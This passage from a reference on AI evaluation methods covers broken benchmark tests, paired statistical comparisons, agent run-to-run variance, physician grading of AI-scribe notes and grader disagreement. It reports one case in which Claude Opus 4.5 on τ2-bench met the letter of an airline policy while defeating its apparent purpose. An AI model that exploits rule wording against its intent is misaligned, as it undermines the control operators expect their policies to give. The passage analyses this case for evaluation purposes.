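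OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has since built a benchmark with criteria from project maintainers. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports Cognition's claim that this benchmark accepts wrong solutions at an 81% lower rate than SWE-Bench Pro.

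Stricter tests can let fewer wrong outputs pass but reject more acceptable ones, as can adding functions to SPADE's sets. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) used strengthened tests to identify wrong code changes, then checked whether the original problem had called for the behavior being tested. The problem clearly required that behavior for only six of the 55 changes labeled wrong. It did not require it for 32, and most of the others were unclear. Some of the changes labeled wrong may therefore have been acceptable.

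The same thing can happen outside software. τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, includes an airline that does not allow flight changes on basic economy bookings. When a customer asked for such a change, the grading rule required the agent to refuse. But the policy allowed passengers to upgrade their cabin, and passengers in a higher cabin could change flights. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the customer and then changing the flight, and the benchmark scored this as a failure.

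Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls this solution insightful and legitimate, and it served the customer better than a refusal would have. But the model's *System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the solution followed the letter of the policy while defeating its apparent purpose. The behavior stopped when the testers stated explicitly that no route to a change was allowed. Before changing the grading rule, someone at the airline would have to decide what the policy was meant to prevent. Unexpected outputs like this one can cause criteria drift.

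These errors can also distort comparisons between models. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70%. After Anthropic corrected the loopholes and several other faults in the tasks and grading, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%.

### The case for rules

People who prefer rules can accept all of this and still argue that the alternatives are worse. METR notes that tests are reusable and need no manual review, so a team can run them on every output after every change. A test gives the same verdict each time it checks the same output, so a change in the score must come from the outputs, although an agent may produce a different output on the next run. A failed rule also identifies a specific condition, so it is easier to debug than a low rating from a judge. Anthropic recommends deterministic graders wherever possible.

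Assertions also take much less work to set up than model judges. According to hamel.dev, an assertion with one rule may need only a few passing and failing examples, whereas a model judge needs 100 to 200 labeled examples for each failure mode. Using a judge to check for valid JSON or a missing database record would be wasteful, and the judge might get the answer wrong.

Rules can run without human labels, but someone has to label outputs to find out how often the rules are wrong. SPADE needed labels to choose among its functions, and OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of its 138 problems. Rerunning a rule doesn't reveal its errors, since a faulty rule gives the same wrong result every time.

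A team can keep the labeling manageable by reading a random sample of the outputs that pass and another of those that fail. This lets the team find bad outputs that the tests accept and good ones that they reject.

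## Choosing between versions of a ticket classifier on a small test set

A team with a grader it trusts can use the scores to choose between versions of a product. Arawjo shows how easily this choice goes wrong, using a program that sorts customer-support tickets into categories. The test compared eight prompts for the same small model, gemma3:1b. They ranged from a bare instruction to versions with a persona, worked examples, step-by-step reasoning or JSON output. Every ticket had a known category, so a simple assertion could grade the answers.

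Arawjo ran all eight prompts on 120 tickets and treated the results as their true performance. He then drew 20 of those tickets at random, 5,000 times, to imitate a developer with a much smaller test set. A developer who picked the highest-scoring prompt would have chosen a suboptimal one 43% of the time.

A 43% chance of missing the best of eight prompts is still much better than the chance from guessing, which is about 88%. The 43% also includes every miss, whether the chosen prompt is one point worse than the best or 20 points worse. A developer who has to release something today loses little by choosing the prompt with the highest test score. The small sample matters more if the team announces an improvement or accepts slower replies to get one.

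Adding error bars of one standard error to each score did not help, because the bars separated only 0.1% of the time. (This must refer to the leader and its close rivals. In the one draw that Arawjo prints, the best prompts scored 65% and the worst 35%, and their bars would not overlap.)

### Comparing answers ticket by ticket

Separate error bars ignore the fact that all eight prompts answered the same tickets. If a draw happens to contain many hard tickets, all the scores tend to fall together, and the differences between them change less. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating a difference for each ticket: +1 if only prompt A is right, −1 if only prompt B is right, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. The variance of the average difference over n tickets is

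Var(difference) = [ Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B) ] / n

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two prompts tend to succeed on the same tickets. It is zero if each prompt is tested on a separate random sample. The table gives made-up results for 100 tickets.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| A wrong | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

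Prompt A classifies 70 of the 100 test tickets correctly and prompt B classifies 60, so A leads by 10 percentage points. Both prompts are correct on 55 of the tickets. The variances of the per-ticket scores are 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 for A and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 for B, and the covariance is 0.55 − 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.13. Because both prompts were tested on the same tickets, the variance of the difference is 0.21 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.13 = 0.19. The paired standard error is √(0.19 / 100), or 4.4 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from 1.5 to 18.5 points. If the same scores had come from two separate samples of 100 tickets, the standard error would be √(0.45 / 100), or 6.7 points, and the interval would run from −3 to 23 points. Separate samples would need about 237 tickets each to be as precise as the paired test.

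Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it requires no extra runs. The team does have to store the result for every ticket, not just the totals. It can also use these results to find the 20 tickets on which the prompts disagreed, which are the ones worth reading.

### Intervals for small pass/fail samples

The intervals above use the normal approximation, which is unreliable for small samples because the interval's width is itself an estimate from the sample. For 19 right answers out of 20, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%.

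The Wilson interval reverses the calculation. It considers each possible true accuracy p and keeps those for which the observed score p̂ is within 1.96 of the standard errors that p would produce:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

A score of 19 out of 20 rules out a true accuracy of 100%, because a classifier with that accuracy would make no errors. The 95% Wilson interval for that score runs from 76% to 99%.

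Another common method, the bootstrap, creates thousands of artificial samples by drawing repeatedly from the original one, and uses the middle 95% of their results as the interval. These samples cannot contain an outcome that the original lacks. If two prompts are right and wrong on the same tickets in a test set of 20, the difference is zero in every sample, and the interval has no width.

For paired pass/fail results, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval. It adds two imaginary tickets, one that only A gets right and one that only B gets right, then applies the paired formula. For two prompts that agree on all 20 tickets, the interval runs from −13 to +13 points. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals for a paired difference contained the true value in Arawjo's simulations.

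| Items | Bootstrap, synthetic data | Bonett-Price, synthetic data | Bootstrap, benchmark data | Bonett-Price, benchmark data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 63% | 99% | 83% | 98% |
| 30 | 76% | 98% | 91% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 97% | 96% | 97% |

The synthetic data are a harsh test because they include many cases in which one version wins nearly all the disagreements. On samples from real benchmark results, the bootstrap was adequate by 100 items. On samples of 20 support tickets, its intervals contained the true difference 88% of the time, compared with 82% for a refinement called BCa.

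Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval for paired results. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett-Price interval had slightly better worst-case coverage (92% against 89%) and took much less computing time. Either interval is better than the bootstrap for a set of 20 tickets.

### Allowing for 28 comparisons

Eight prompts form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good and the 28 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one 95% interval wrongly excluding zero would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. The comparisons share prompts and tickets, so the actual figure will differ, but the chance of a false finding still grows with the number of pairs, much as the chance of a false failure grows with the number of assertions.

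The Šidák correction widens each interval so that all 28 together should contain their true values in at least 95% of samples. Each one needs a confidence level of 0.95 to the power 1/28, or 99.8%, so it extends 3.12 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. In the made-up example, the Bonett-Price interval for prompt A's 10-point lead runs from 1 to 19 points if A and B are the only prompts, but from −4 to 24 if they are one of 28 pairs.

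The bootstrap intervals were unreliable before the Šidák correction, and widening them did not fix this. At least one of the 28 corrected intervals missed its true value in about 90% of draws, when the target was 5%. For the corrected Bonett-Price intervals this happened in only 0.6% of draws, so they are wider than they need to be and will fail to detect some real differences.

The corrected Bonett-Price intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws with 20 tickets, but in 97% with 80 tickets. With 80, they also ruled out about two of the other seven prompts. They never ruled out the best prompt across 1,500 draws.

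The 97% is probably too optimistic for a fresh set of 80 tickets. In this demonstration, the results on all 120 tickets count as the truth. A sample of 80 different tickets contains two-thirds of those 120, so its results cannot differ much from the results on the full set. The figures also come from one small model and one set of tickets.

A team can reduce the number of comparisons by deciding in advance which ones matter. If it only wants to know whether any of seven new prompts beats the current one, it needs seven comparisons, and the Šidák multiplier falls from 3.12 to 2.68.

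The winner's score is also likely to be higher than its true accuracy, because the team chose the winner for its high score. If eight prompts each had a true accuracy of 60% and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the highest score on a 20-ticket test would average about 71%. Testing the winner on new tickets gives a fairer estimate.

### How many items are enough

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two versions with accuracies pA and pB, tested on separate samples, the number of items needed per version is roughly

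n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB) ] / (pB − pA)²

Using 1.96 keeps the false alarm rate at 5%, and adding 0.84 raises the power from 50% to 80%. To distinguish 90% accuracy from 93%, a team needs 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0651) / 0.0009, or about 1,350 items per version. For a paired test, the team subtracts twice the covariance from the sum in brackets.

| True accuracies | Items per version, separate samples | Shared items, if the correlation is 0.5 |
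|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 | 40 |
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 100 |
| 90% and 93% | 1,350 | 690 |
| 90% and 92% | 3,200 | 1,600 |

Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969. The example assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.5. The paired difference then has a variance of 1/12, which Miller miscalculates as 1/9. The correct answer is 727 questions, which doesn't change the general point.

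This is consistent with Anthropic's advice to begin with 20 to 50 tasks, which is meant for early changes with large effects. Detecting a rise from 60% to 90% with 80% power takes 29 tasks per version if each version is tested on a separate sample. The 15 sessions mentioned at the start of this reference would detect it only about half the time. Anthropic adds that mature agents may need larger and harder tests.

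Which advice applies therefore depends on the size of the expected improvement. With 50 tasks per version and a starting accuracy of 60%, a team can reliably detect a rise of about 24 points, or about 18 if both versions attempt the same tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5. A classifier that is already 90% accurate cannot improve by that much, but a set of 50 would still be useful for detecting a change that makes it much worse.

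Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that the usual statistical standards apply to any test that produces both successes and failures, however hard the tasks are. Some people defend small test sets of hard tasks because an agent cannot solve such tasks by guessing, so each result carries more information. Wang accepts this for extreme cases, such as a model solving an important open problem, where even a single result shows something.

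### Tickets that resemble one another

All these sample sizes assume independent items. Support tickets about the same outage, or tickets that a developer wrote by varying a few templates, will tend to be right or wrong together. For groups of m items, survey statisticians describe the loss of precision with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Eighty tickets in groups of five, with ρ = 0.3, have a design effect of 2.2 and give about as much information as 36 independent tickets.

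Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when school mathematics problems are generated from many templates or only a few. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across samples. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. An ordinary 95% interval had the same width in both cases, but its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

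The templates were an extreme case, with ρ around 0.74. For SWE-bench Verified, where the groups are software projects, Qiu found a typical ρ below 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from only two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the observed covariance between items in the same group. This method needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole projects, and its intervals had 53% coverage with two projects and 0% with one, because a single project gives no information about how projects differ. Estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect restored coverage to 93–98%. A team with old test results can do the same. Without them, it's better to collect tickets from many customers and incidents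 than to write more variants of the same few.

### Agents that give different results each time

A classifier usually gives a short answer, but an agent may take dozens of steps, and a small difference early on can change everything after it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same agent on one programming problem. The first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) were identical. Then one run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

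One study ran combinations of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. A developer who ran each version once could easily mistake such a gap for an improvement.

Some tasks contribute much more to this variation than others. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one agent on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios in every run, failed one in every run, and had mixed results on the other 16.

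The uncertainty in an agent's average score has two parts. If B is the variance between tasks in their true success rates, W is the average variance within a task from run to run, and the agent attempts each of n tasks K times, then

Var(score) = ( B + W / K ) / n

More runs per task reduce only W, the variance between runs on the same task, and leave B, the variance between tasks, unchanged. In an example by Miller, where success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, W is twice B. Going from one run per task to two then reduces the total variance by a third, four runs reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. If the total number of runs is fixed, a team gets the most precision by using each run on a new task. Repeats make sense when labeled tasks are scarce or expensive, as tickets with good labels often are. The team should average the repeats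 for each ticket before computing a standard error, because five runs on each of 20 tickets do not give 100 independent results.

Repeats are especially useful in a paired comparison. Similar versions tend to fail on the same tasks, so pairing removes much of the variation between tasks, and most of what remains is variation between runs. According to Wang, two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable with one run and no pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

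Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36, if single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. This calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so a team can use the runs to find out whether one agent is better at those tasks, but not whether it would be better at new ones. Wang criticises other benchmark studies for measuring only this run-to-run variation.

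A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks each token. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove randomness, because this changes the system being tested. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Its scores at zero still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%, because the software and hardware that run the model also introduce small differences.

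### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't tell a team how consistent its agent is. Two other measures do this. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task with success rate p and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts (pass@3), but only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3). Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one good result is enough and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time. Pass@k is relevant only if a person or a test can identify the successful attempt. Reporting an agent's best run can also hide inconsistent performance. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, two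 models both reached 0.80 on one task in their best runs, but one of them could not repeat it.

To estimate either measure for a whole test set, a team has to calculate it for each task and then average the results. If every task has a 75% success rate, pass^3 is 42%. If three-quarters of the tasks always succeed and the rest always fail, the average success rate is still 75%, but pass^3 rises to 75%. Real agents fall between these extremes. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all its tasks had been equally hard, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 would have been 0.5%.

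For a task with c successes in m runs, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 56 / 120, or 47%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%. That method overestimates pass^3 on average, because chance variation in the observed rate raises the average of its cube.

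Success rates also multiply across the steps of a single run, so 50 independent steps at 99% each give a success rate of 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, for the whole task. Real agents can do better if they notice and correct their mistakes, or worse if one error makes the next more likely.

Long tasks also magnify small improvements. Raising the success rate of each step from 99% to 99.8% would raise the success rate of the whole task from 61% to 90%, a difference that a team could detect with about 30 tasks per version.

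## Physicians grading a sample of AI-written clinical notes

Clinicians have to grade AI-written notes themselves because the notes have no answer key, unlike the tickets in the classifier test, which all had known categories. They usually have time to grade only a sample.

In July and August 2024, UC Davis Health, an academic medical center in California, tried out an AI scribe, a program that listens to a visit and drafts a note for the physician to correct and sign. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with the scribe and graded 356 of them, or 4.7%.

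### The grading form and its results

The physicians answered four questions about each draft. Did it contain something from the visit that was wrong or attributed to the wrong person (an accidental inclusion)? Did it leave out anything the physician would have recorded without the scribe (an omission)? Did it contain something nobody said (a hallucination)? Did it include or omit anything that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients (bias)? The physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form.

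The physician rated the harm each error could cause if left uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). Reporting an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram received a 2, and wrongly stating that the patient had diabetes received a 4. Wrongly stating that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, received a 5.

| Error type | Notes affected | Share of 356 | Rated 1–3 | Rated 4–5 |
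|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 18.0% | 57 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 | 11.5% | 32 | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 | 9.3% | 28 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 | 1.1% | 2 | 2 |

In all, 114 notes (32%) had at least one of these errors. The physicians also found errors they rated 0, such as advice on substance abuse that the clinician had not given, but the study groups these with "no concerns".

Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations accounted for more of the serious ratings. The counts are too small to show that a hallucination is more likely to be serious than an omission, but the difference is a reason for a team to record the severity of errors as well as their number.

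The 23 serious errors occurred in 19 notes, or 5.3% of the sample. The abstract of a preprint by Taylor and colleagues gave this share as 2.5%, which matches the share of notes with a serious hallucination. The published version counts notes with any serious error. If the 5.3% rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts would have contained a serious error before the physician corrected them.

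The study also combines the four ratings into a quality score from 0 to 4, subtracting 0.2 for each point of severity. A note with one severity-4 hallucination scores 3.2, the same as a note with one trivial error of each type. A note whose only error is rated 5 still scores exactly 3, so only 11 notes scored below 3, although 19 had a serious error.

### Which notes the physicians graded

The project team asked each physician to grade 20 drafts, 10 on each of two days. Most graded fewer, and the median was 11. The one endocrinologist graded none, so there were at most 30 graders. The team wanted the drafts to cover most of a day's visits but does not report choosing them at random. A physician short of time could have skipped the long, complicated visits, where a scribe may be more likely to make mistakes.

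The sample also gives too little weight to heavy users. The busiest physician created 809 notes with the scribe, 11% of the total, while a physician who graded the median of 11 notes supplied only 3% of the sample. Suppose two physicians each grade 10 notes. One wrote 800 notes and finds an omission in 1 of the 10, and the other wrote 40 and finds omissions in 3. The sample rate is 20%, but the estimate for all 840 notes is (800 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.3) / 840, or 11%. Taylor and colleagues could have weighted their results this way, but weighting cannot correct for all the physicians being volunteers and early adopters.

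The physicians graded notes from their own visits, usually within hours, which helped because they knew what had happened in the room. But Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that a reader can recognise a wrong statement on the page but has to recall what was omitted. In their study, medical residents read scripts of real visits aloud to two scribes and then checked the drafts. They found errors in 31 of 44 notes (70%), and 88 of the 127 errors were omissions. If the UC Davis physicians noticed, say, only 70% of omissions and never reported a false one, the true omission rate would be 26% instead of the reported 18%.

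Asking physicians to grade a set number of notes is still much better than waiting for them to complain. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied optional comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco sent about their AI scribe. They commented on 467 of 50,123 visits, or 0.9%. One physician sent 151 of the comments, and 415 of the 470 physicians sent none. One category of complaints, about sleep medicine, apparently came from a single specialist. Physicians may also correct a note without commenting, so 0.9% is not an error rate.

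### How precise the 18% is

If the 356 notes were independent, the standard error of the 18% omission rate would be √(0.18 × 0.82 / 356), or 2.0 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from about 14% to 22%.

Notes from the same physician are probably not independent. An AI scribe may work better for some specialties or ways of speaking, and physicians differ in what they consider worth recording. The average share of words each physician changed in the AI-written notes ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

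The design effect, used earlier for groups of similar support tickets, also applies to physicians. With 30 graders, the average is 11.87 notes each. Taylor and colleagues do not report the within-physician correlation ρ, so the value of 0.1 used here is an assumption:

Design effect = 1 + (11.87 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.087

The variance roughly doubles, and the effective sample size falls to 356 / 2.087, or 171 notes. Dividing the notes among all 31 volunteers gives 174. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumption.

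| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Effective number of notes | Margin around 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 356 | ±4.0 points |
| 0.05 | 1.54 | 231 | ±5.0 points |
| 0.1 | 2.09 | 171 | ±5.8 points |
| 0.2 | 3.17 | 112 | ±7.1 points |
| 0.3 | 4.26 | 84 | ±8.2 points |

The real loss would be somewhat larger, because some physicians graded more notes than others and the formula assumes equal groups.

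When each physician grades more notes, the effective number of notes grows more slowly than the total. If all 30 physicians had graded the 20 notes requested, the total would have risen to 600, but with ρ = 0.1 the effective number would have risen only from 171 to 207. Sixty physicians grading six notes each would have given an effective number of 240. The effective number cannot exceed the number of physicians divided by ρ, which is 300 for 30 physicians, no matter how many notes each one grades.

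This correction matters if UC Davis wants to predict how the scribe will do for physicians who have not used it yet. If it only wants to know the error rate for these 30 physicians, differences between them are not sampling error, and a random sample of each one's notes would give a narrower interval. Neither calculation accounts for skipped visits or forgotten omissions, and a larger sample of the same kind would not fix either problem.

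### Designing a better sample

To avoid these problems, a hospital can have a program draw notes at random from the log of all visits, so that nobody chooses which ones to grade. It can also divide the notes into groups, or strata, and sample each group separately. If group h contains a share W of all notes and has an error rate p in its sample of n notes, the overall estimate and its variance are

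p(overall) = Σ Wₕ pₕ

Var = Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ

Suppose that 10% of notes record a change of medication and that 20% of those contain a serious error, compared with 3% of the rest. The true overall error rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3%, or 4.7%. A simple random sample of 400 notes would include only about 40 medication notes, so the margin of error for their error rate would be 12 percentage points. If the hospital instead samples 200 notes from each group, that margin shrinks to 5.5 points, while the margin for the overall rate barely changes, from 2.1 to 2.2 points. To estimate the overall rate, the hospital then has to weight the two groups' error rates by 10% and 90%, because pooling the 400 grades would give 11.5%.

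The number of notes needed for a margin of d is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² × design effect

Estimating an omission rate near 18% with a margin of 3 points requires 630 independent notes. With about 12 notes per physician and a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between notes from the same physician, the requirement rises to about 1,300 notes from 110 physicians. With only 30 physicians, no number of notes would bring the margin below 4.3 points.

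Some of the notes need a second grader. When each physician grades only their own notes, a high error rate could mean that the scribe works badly for that physician or that the physician grades strictly. A colleague who grades the same notes from a recording, without seeing the first grades, helps distinguish these explanations. Grading every note twice would halve the number a team could cover, so double-grading a random subset is a sensible compromise.

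In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend that clinicians grade independently and that the team decide in advance how to settle disagreements. They also recommend keeping the original grades, because the final labels don't show how often the graders disagreed. They suggest also checking some of the notes on which the graders agreed, since both may have missed the same error. They acknowledge that the feasibility and benefits of these proposals need testing.

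A majority vote is a common way to settle disagreements between physicians. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) used three physicians to grade answers to questions about health records. If each physician is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. The gain is smaller when they tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote can't catch an omission that none of them noticed. For a factual dispute, a third clinician who can check the recording may be more useful than one who can only add another opinion.

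When AI-written notes are compared with human notes, graders should not know which are which. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* describes as a major limitation that its graders did know. It acknowledges that the origin of the reports could have been hidden, and that the graders' knowledge may have contributed to the large difference it found. In a Veterans Health Administration study summarised by NEJM Clinician, 11 AI scribes and three human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of each of five simulated visits, and six blinded raters scored every note. The AI notes were consistently worse, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

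UC Davis had no human-written notes for comparison, so hiding whether a person or an AI wrote each note would have served little purpose. Its graders would still have benefited from better-defined severity levels. They gave a 4 to an improper medication dose in the plan, but a 3 to a note that wrongly said a patient was taking methadone, a powerful opioid. Both ratings may have been reasonable in context, but without written examples for each level, nobody can tell whether two physicians would have given the same rating.

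### A similar rate from a very different audit

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations included recordings of doctors with actors as patients, simulated American visits, and scripts the researchers wrote. A language model searched each note 12 times, proposed 13,678 possible errors, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Two models then compared each of these with the transcript and were told to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. The researchers work for a company that sells evaluation tools, but they did not test or use any of its products.

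After this process, 618 findings remained, in 31.3% of the notes. The models sometimes reported the same error more than once, so the researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

| | UC Davis | Three-scribe audit |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with any error | 32.0% | 31.3% |
| Notes with an omission | 18.0% | 15.4% |
| Omissions as a share of errors or findings | 45% | 23% |
| Share in the most serious category | 16% | 77% |

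The share of notes with an error is almost the same, but this is partly a coincidence, because Fox and colleagues' figure depends on the standard used. They rechecked 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes. Under the strict instructions, 27.8% of those notes had an error. When they told one of the models to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the figure rose to 96.5%. With the strict instructions but only the more lenient of the two models, it was 54.8%.

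The audit's strictness also helps explain the last two rows of the table. The models upheld 32% of the proposed errors in doses and measurements but only 6% of the proposed omissions, since it is easier to argue that a missing fact was unimportant than that a wrong number was right. They discarded most minor errors before anyone rated severity, so a large share of the remaining findings were serious. The two severity scales also differ.

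The error rate also depended on the choice of consultations, with errors in 43% of notes from the UK recordings, 28% from the American visits and 17% from the scripts. One scribe wrote two notes per consultation and had the lowest rate, so weighting the three scribes equally would raise the overall rate to about 35%. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, and some invented a name, sex or date. Leaving out those errors lowers the overall rate to 24.8%.

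Fox and colleagues calculated their interval by resampling whole consultations, because notes from the same consultation share a transcript. The interval runs from 27.0% to 35.6%, compared with 27.6% to 35.3% when the notes are treated as independent. The ratio of the widths implies a design effect of about 1.25, or a correlation of roughly 0.08 among the four notes from each consultation. We can't infer from this the correlation within a UC Davis physician's notes, where one person's standards also affect every grade.

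Two physicians checked small samples of the audit's findings without knowing which ones the models had upheld. They accepted 32 of 33 upheld findings, but also all 13 that the models had rejected and the researchers had mixed in. The physicians may have applied a more lenient standard than the models, or they may have tended to accept any alleged error they were shown. To tell which explanation is right, a team should mix in alleged errors that it knows to be false.

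### When experts disagree

All these methods treat a qualified person's verdict as the reference, but qualified people often disagree. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to transcripts of 124 consultations and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI's warnings were meaningful.

In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers planted 117 subtle errors in medical text, and pairs from a panel of 12 qualified and trainee clinicians judged whether each error was clinically meaningful. The pairs agreed on 81 errors (69%). The totals imply that both clinicians considered 76 errors meaningful, both considered five not meaningful, and they disagreed on 36, so when one clinician judged an error not meaningful, the other agreed only 22% of the time.

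Different agreement statistics can give very different values for the same data. If q is the share of "yes" answers, kappa uses q² + (1 − q)² for chance agreement, calculated from the pooled answers, while Gwet's AC1 uses 2q(1 − q). Here q is 0.80, so chance agreement is 0.68 for kappa and 0.32 for AC1. Kappa is then 0.03, almost no better than chance, while AC1 is 0.55. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a similar gap for scientists who judged whether comments in peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 86% of 908 comments, with a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82. A team should publish the counts so that readers can see how often graders agreed on the rarer answer.

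Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, and some arises because a question has more than one reasonable answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such questions indeterminate. They argue that forcing graders to choose one answer discards information, and propose letting graders mark every answer they consider reasonable.

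Suppose physicians must pass or fail each of 1,000 notes, and they fail 180 for omissions. If they would also have accepted a pass for 60 of those 180, and a fail for 120 of the 820 they passed, then 12% of the notes are clear failures and another 18% could be graded either way. The failure rate from the forced answers is also 18%, but a confidence interval around it doesn't measure how many verdicts were arguable.

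Guerdan and colleagues tested the effects of forcing graders to pick one answer, using eight language models as judges on 11 grading tasks. In one task, the judge that agreed best with people's forced answers, by one common measure, misestimated the share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points more than the most accurate judge did. The original graders had given only single answers, so the researchers had to assume how often they would also have accepted another, and the size of the problem for real graders remains uncertain.

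They first recommend writing a better question where possible, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe". Otherwise, a team can collect all the reasonable answers for a small subset of items. In their simulations, 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to recover most of the benefit.

Abou Mrad and colleagues partly answer the objection, although they were not responding to this work. They distinguish questions of fact from matters of judgment. Whether a note records the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns is a question of fact, so if graders disagree, someone made a mistake and the team should resolve the disagreement. Judging whether a note is complete enough is partly a matter of opinion. For such questions, they recommend reporting the disagreement and checking whether other defensible labels would change the conclusion.

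By this test, the UC Davis figure for hallucinations is easier to defend than the one for omissions. A recording can show whether anyone said something, if it is audible. But the form defined an omission as information "you would have included", so two physicians could give opposite answers about the same note and both be right. A hospital that would accept a 12% omission rate but not 30% should first agree on what every note must contain, because grading more notes with the same question would only give a more precise average of what its physicians habitually include.

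## Insurance approvals that outgrew human review

At UC Davis, a physician corrected and signed every AI-written note, so a person could still catch errors that the graders missed. An automated insurance approval can take effect without anyone checking it. American insurers require approval, known as prior authorization, before they cover certain treatments. According to AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), private insurers in the Medicare Advantage program alone made nearly 53 million of these decisions in 2024, or about 145,000 a day.

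Anterior sells insurers a system that reads a patient's medical records, answers the questions in the insurer's guideline, and recommends either approving the request or escalating it to a clinician. It never recommends a denial. *Mission-Critical Evals at Scale* (Lovejoy, 2025), a talk about the company's methods, gives an example of an error that is hard to spot. One guideline question for deciding whether to cover a neck MRI was whether the patient had had a brain MRI "suspicious for" multiple sclerosis. The system answered yes, gave the date of a brain scan, listed the regions with abnormal white matter, and noted that the findings were consistent with multiple sclerosis.

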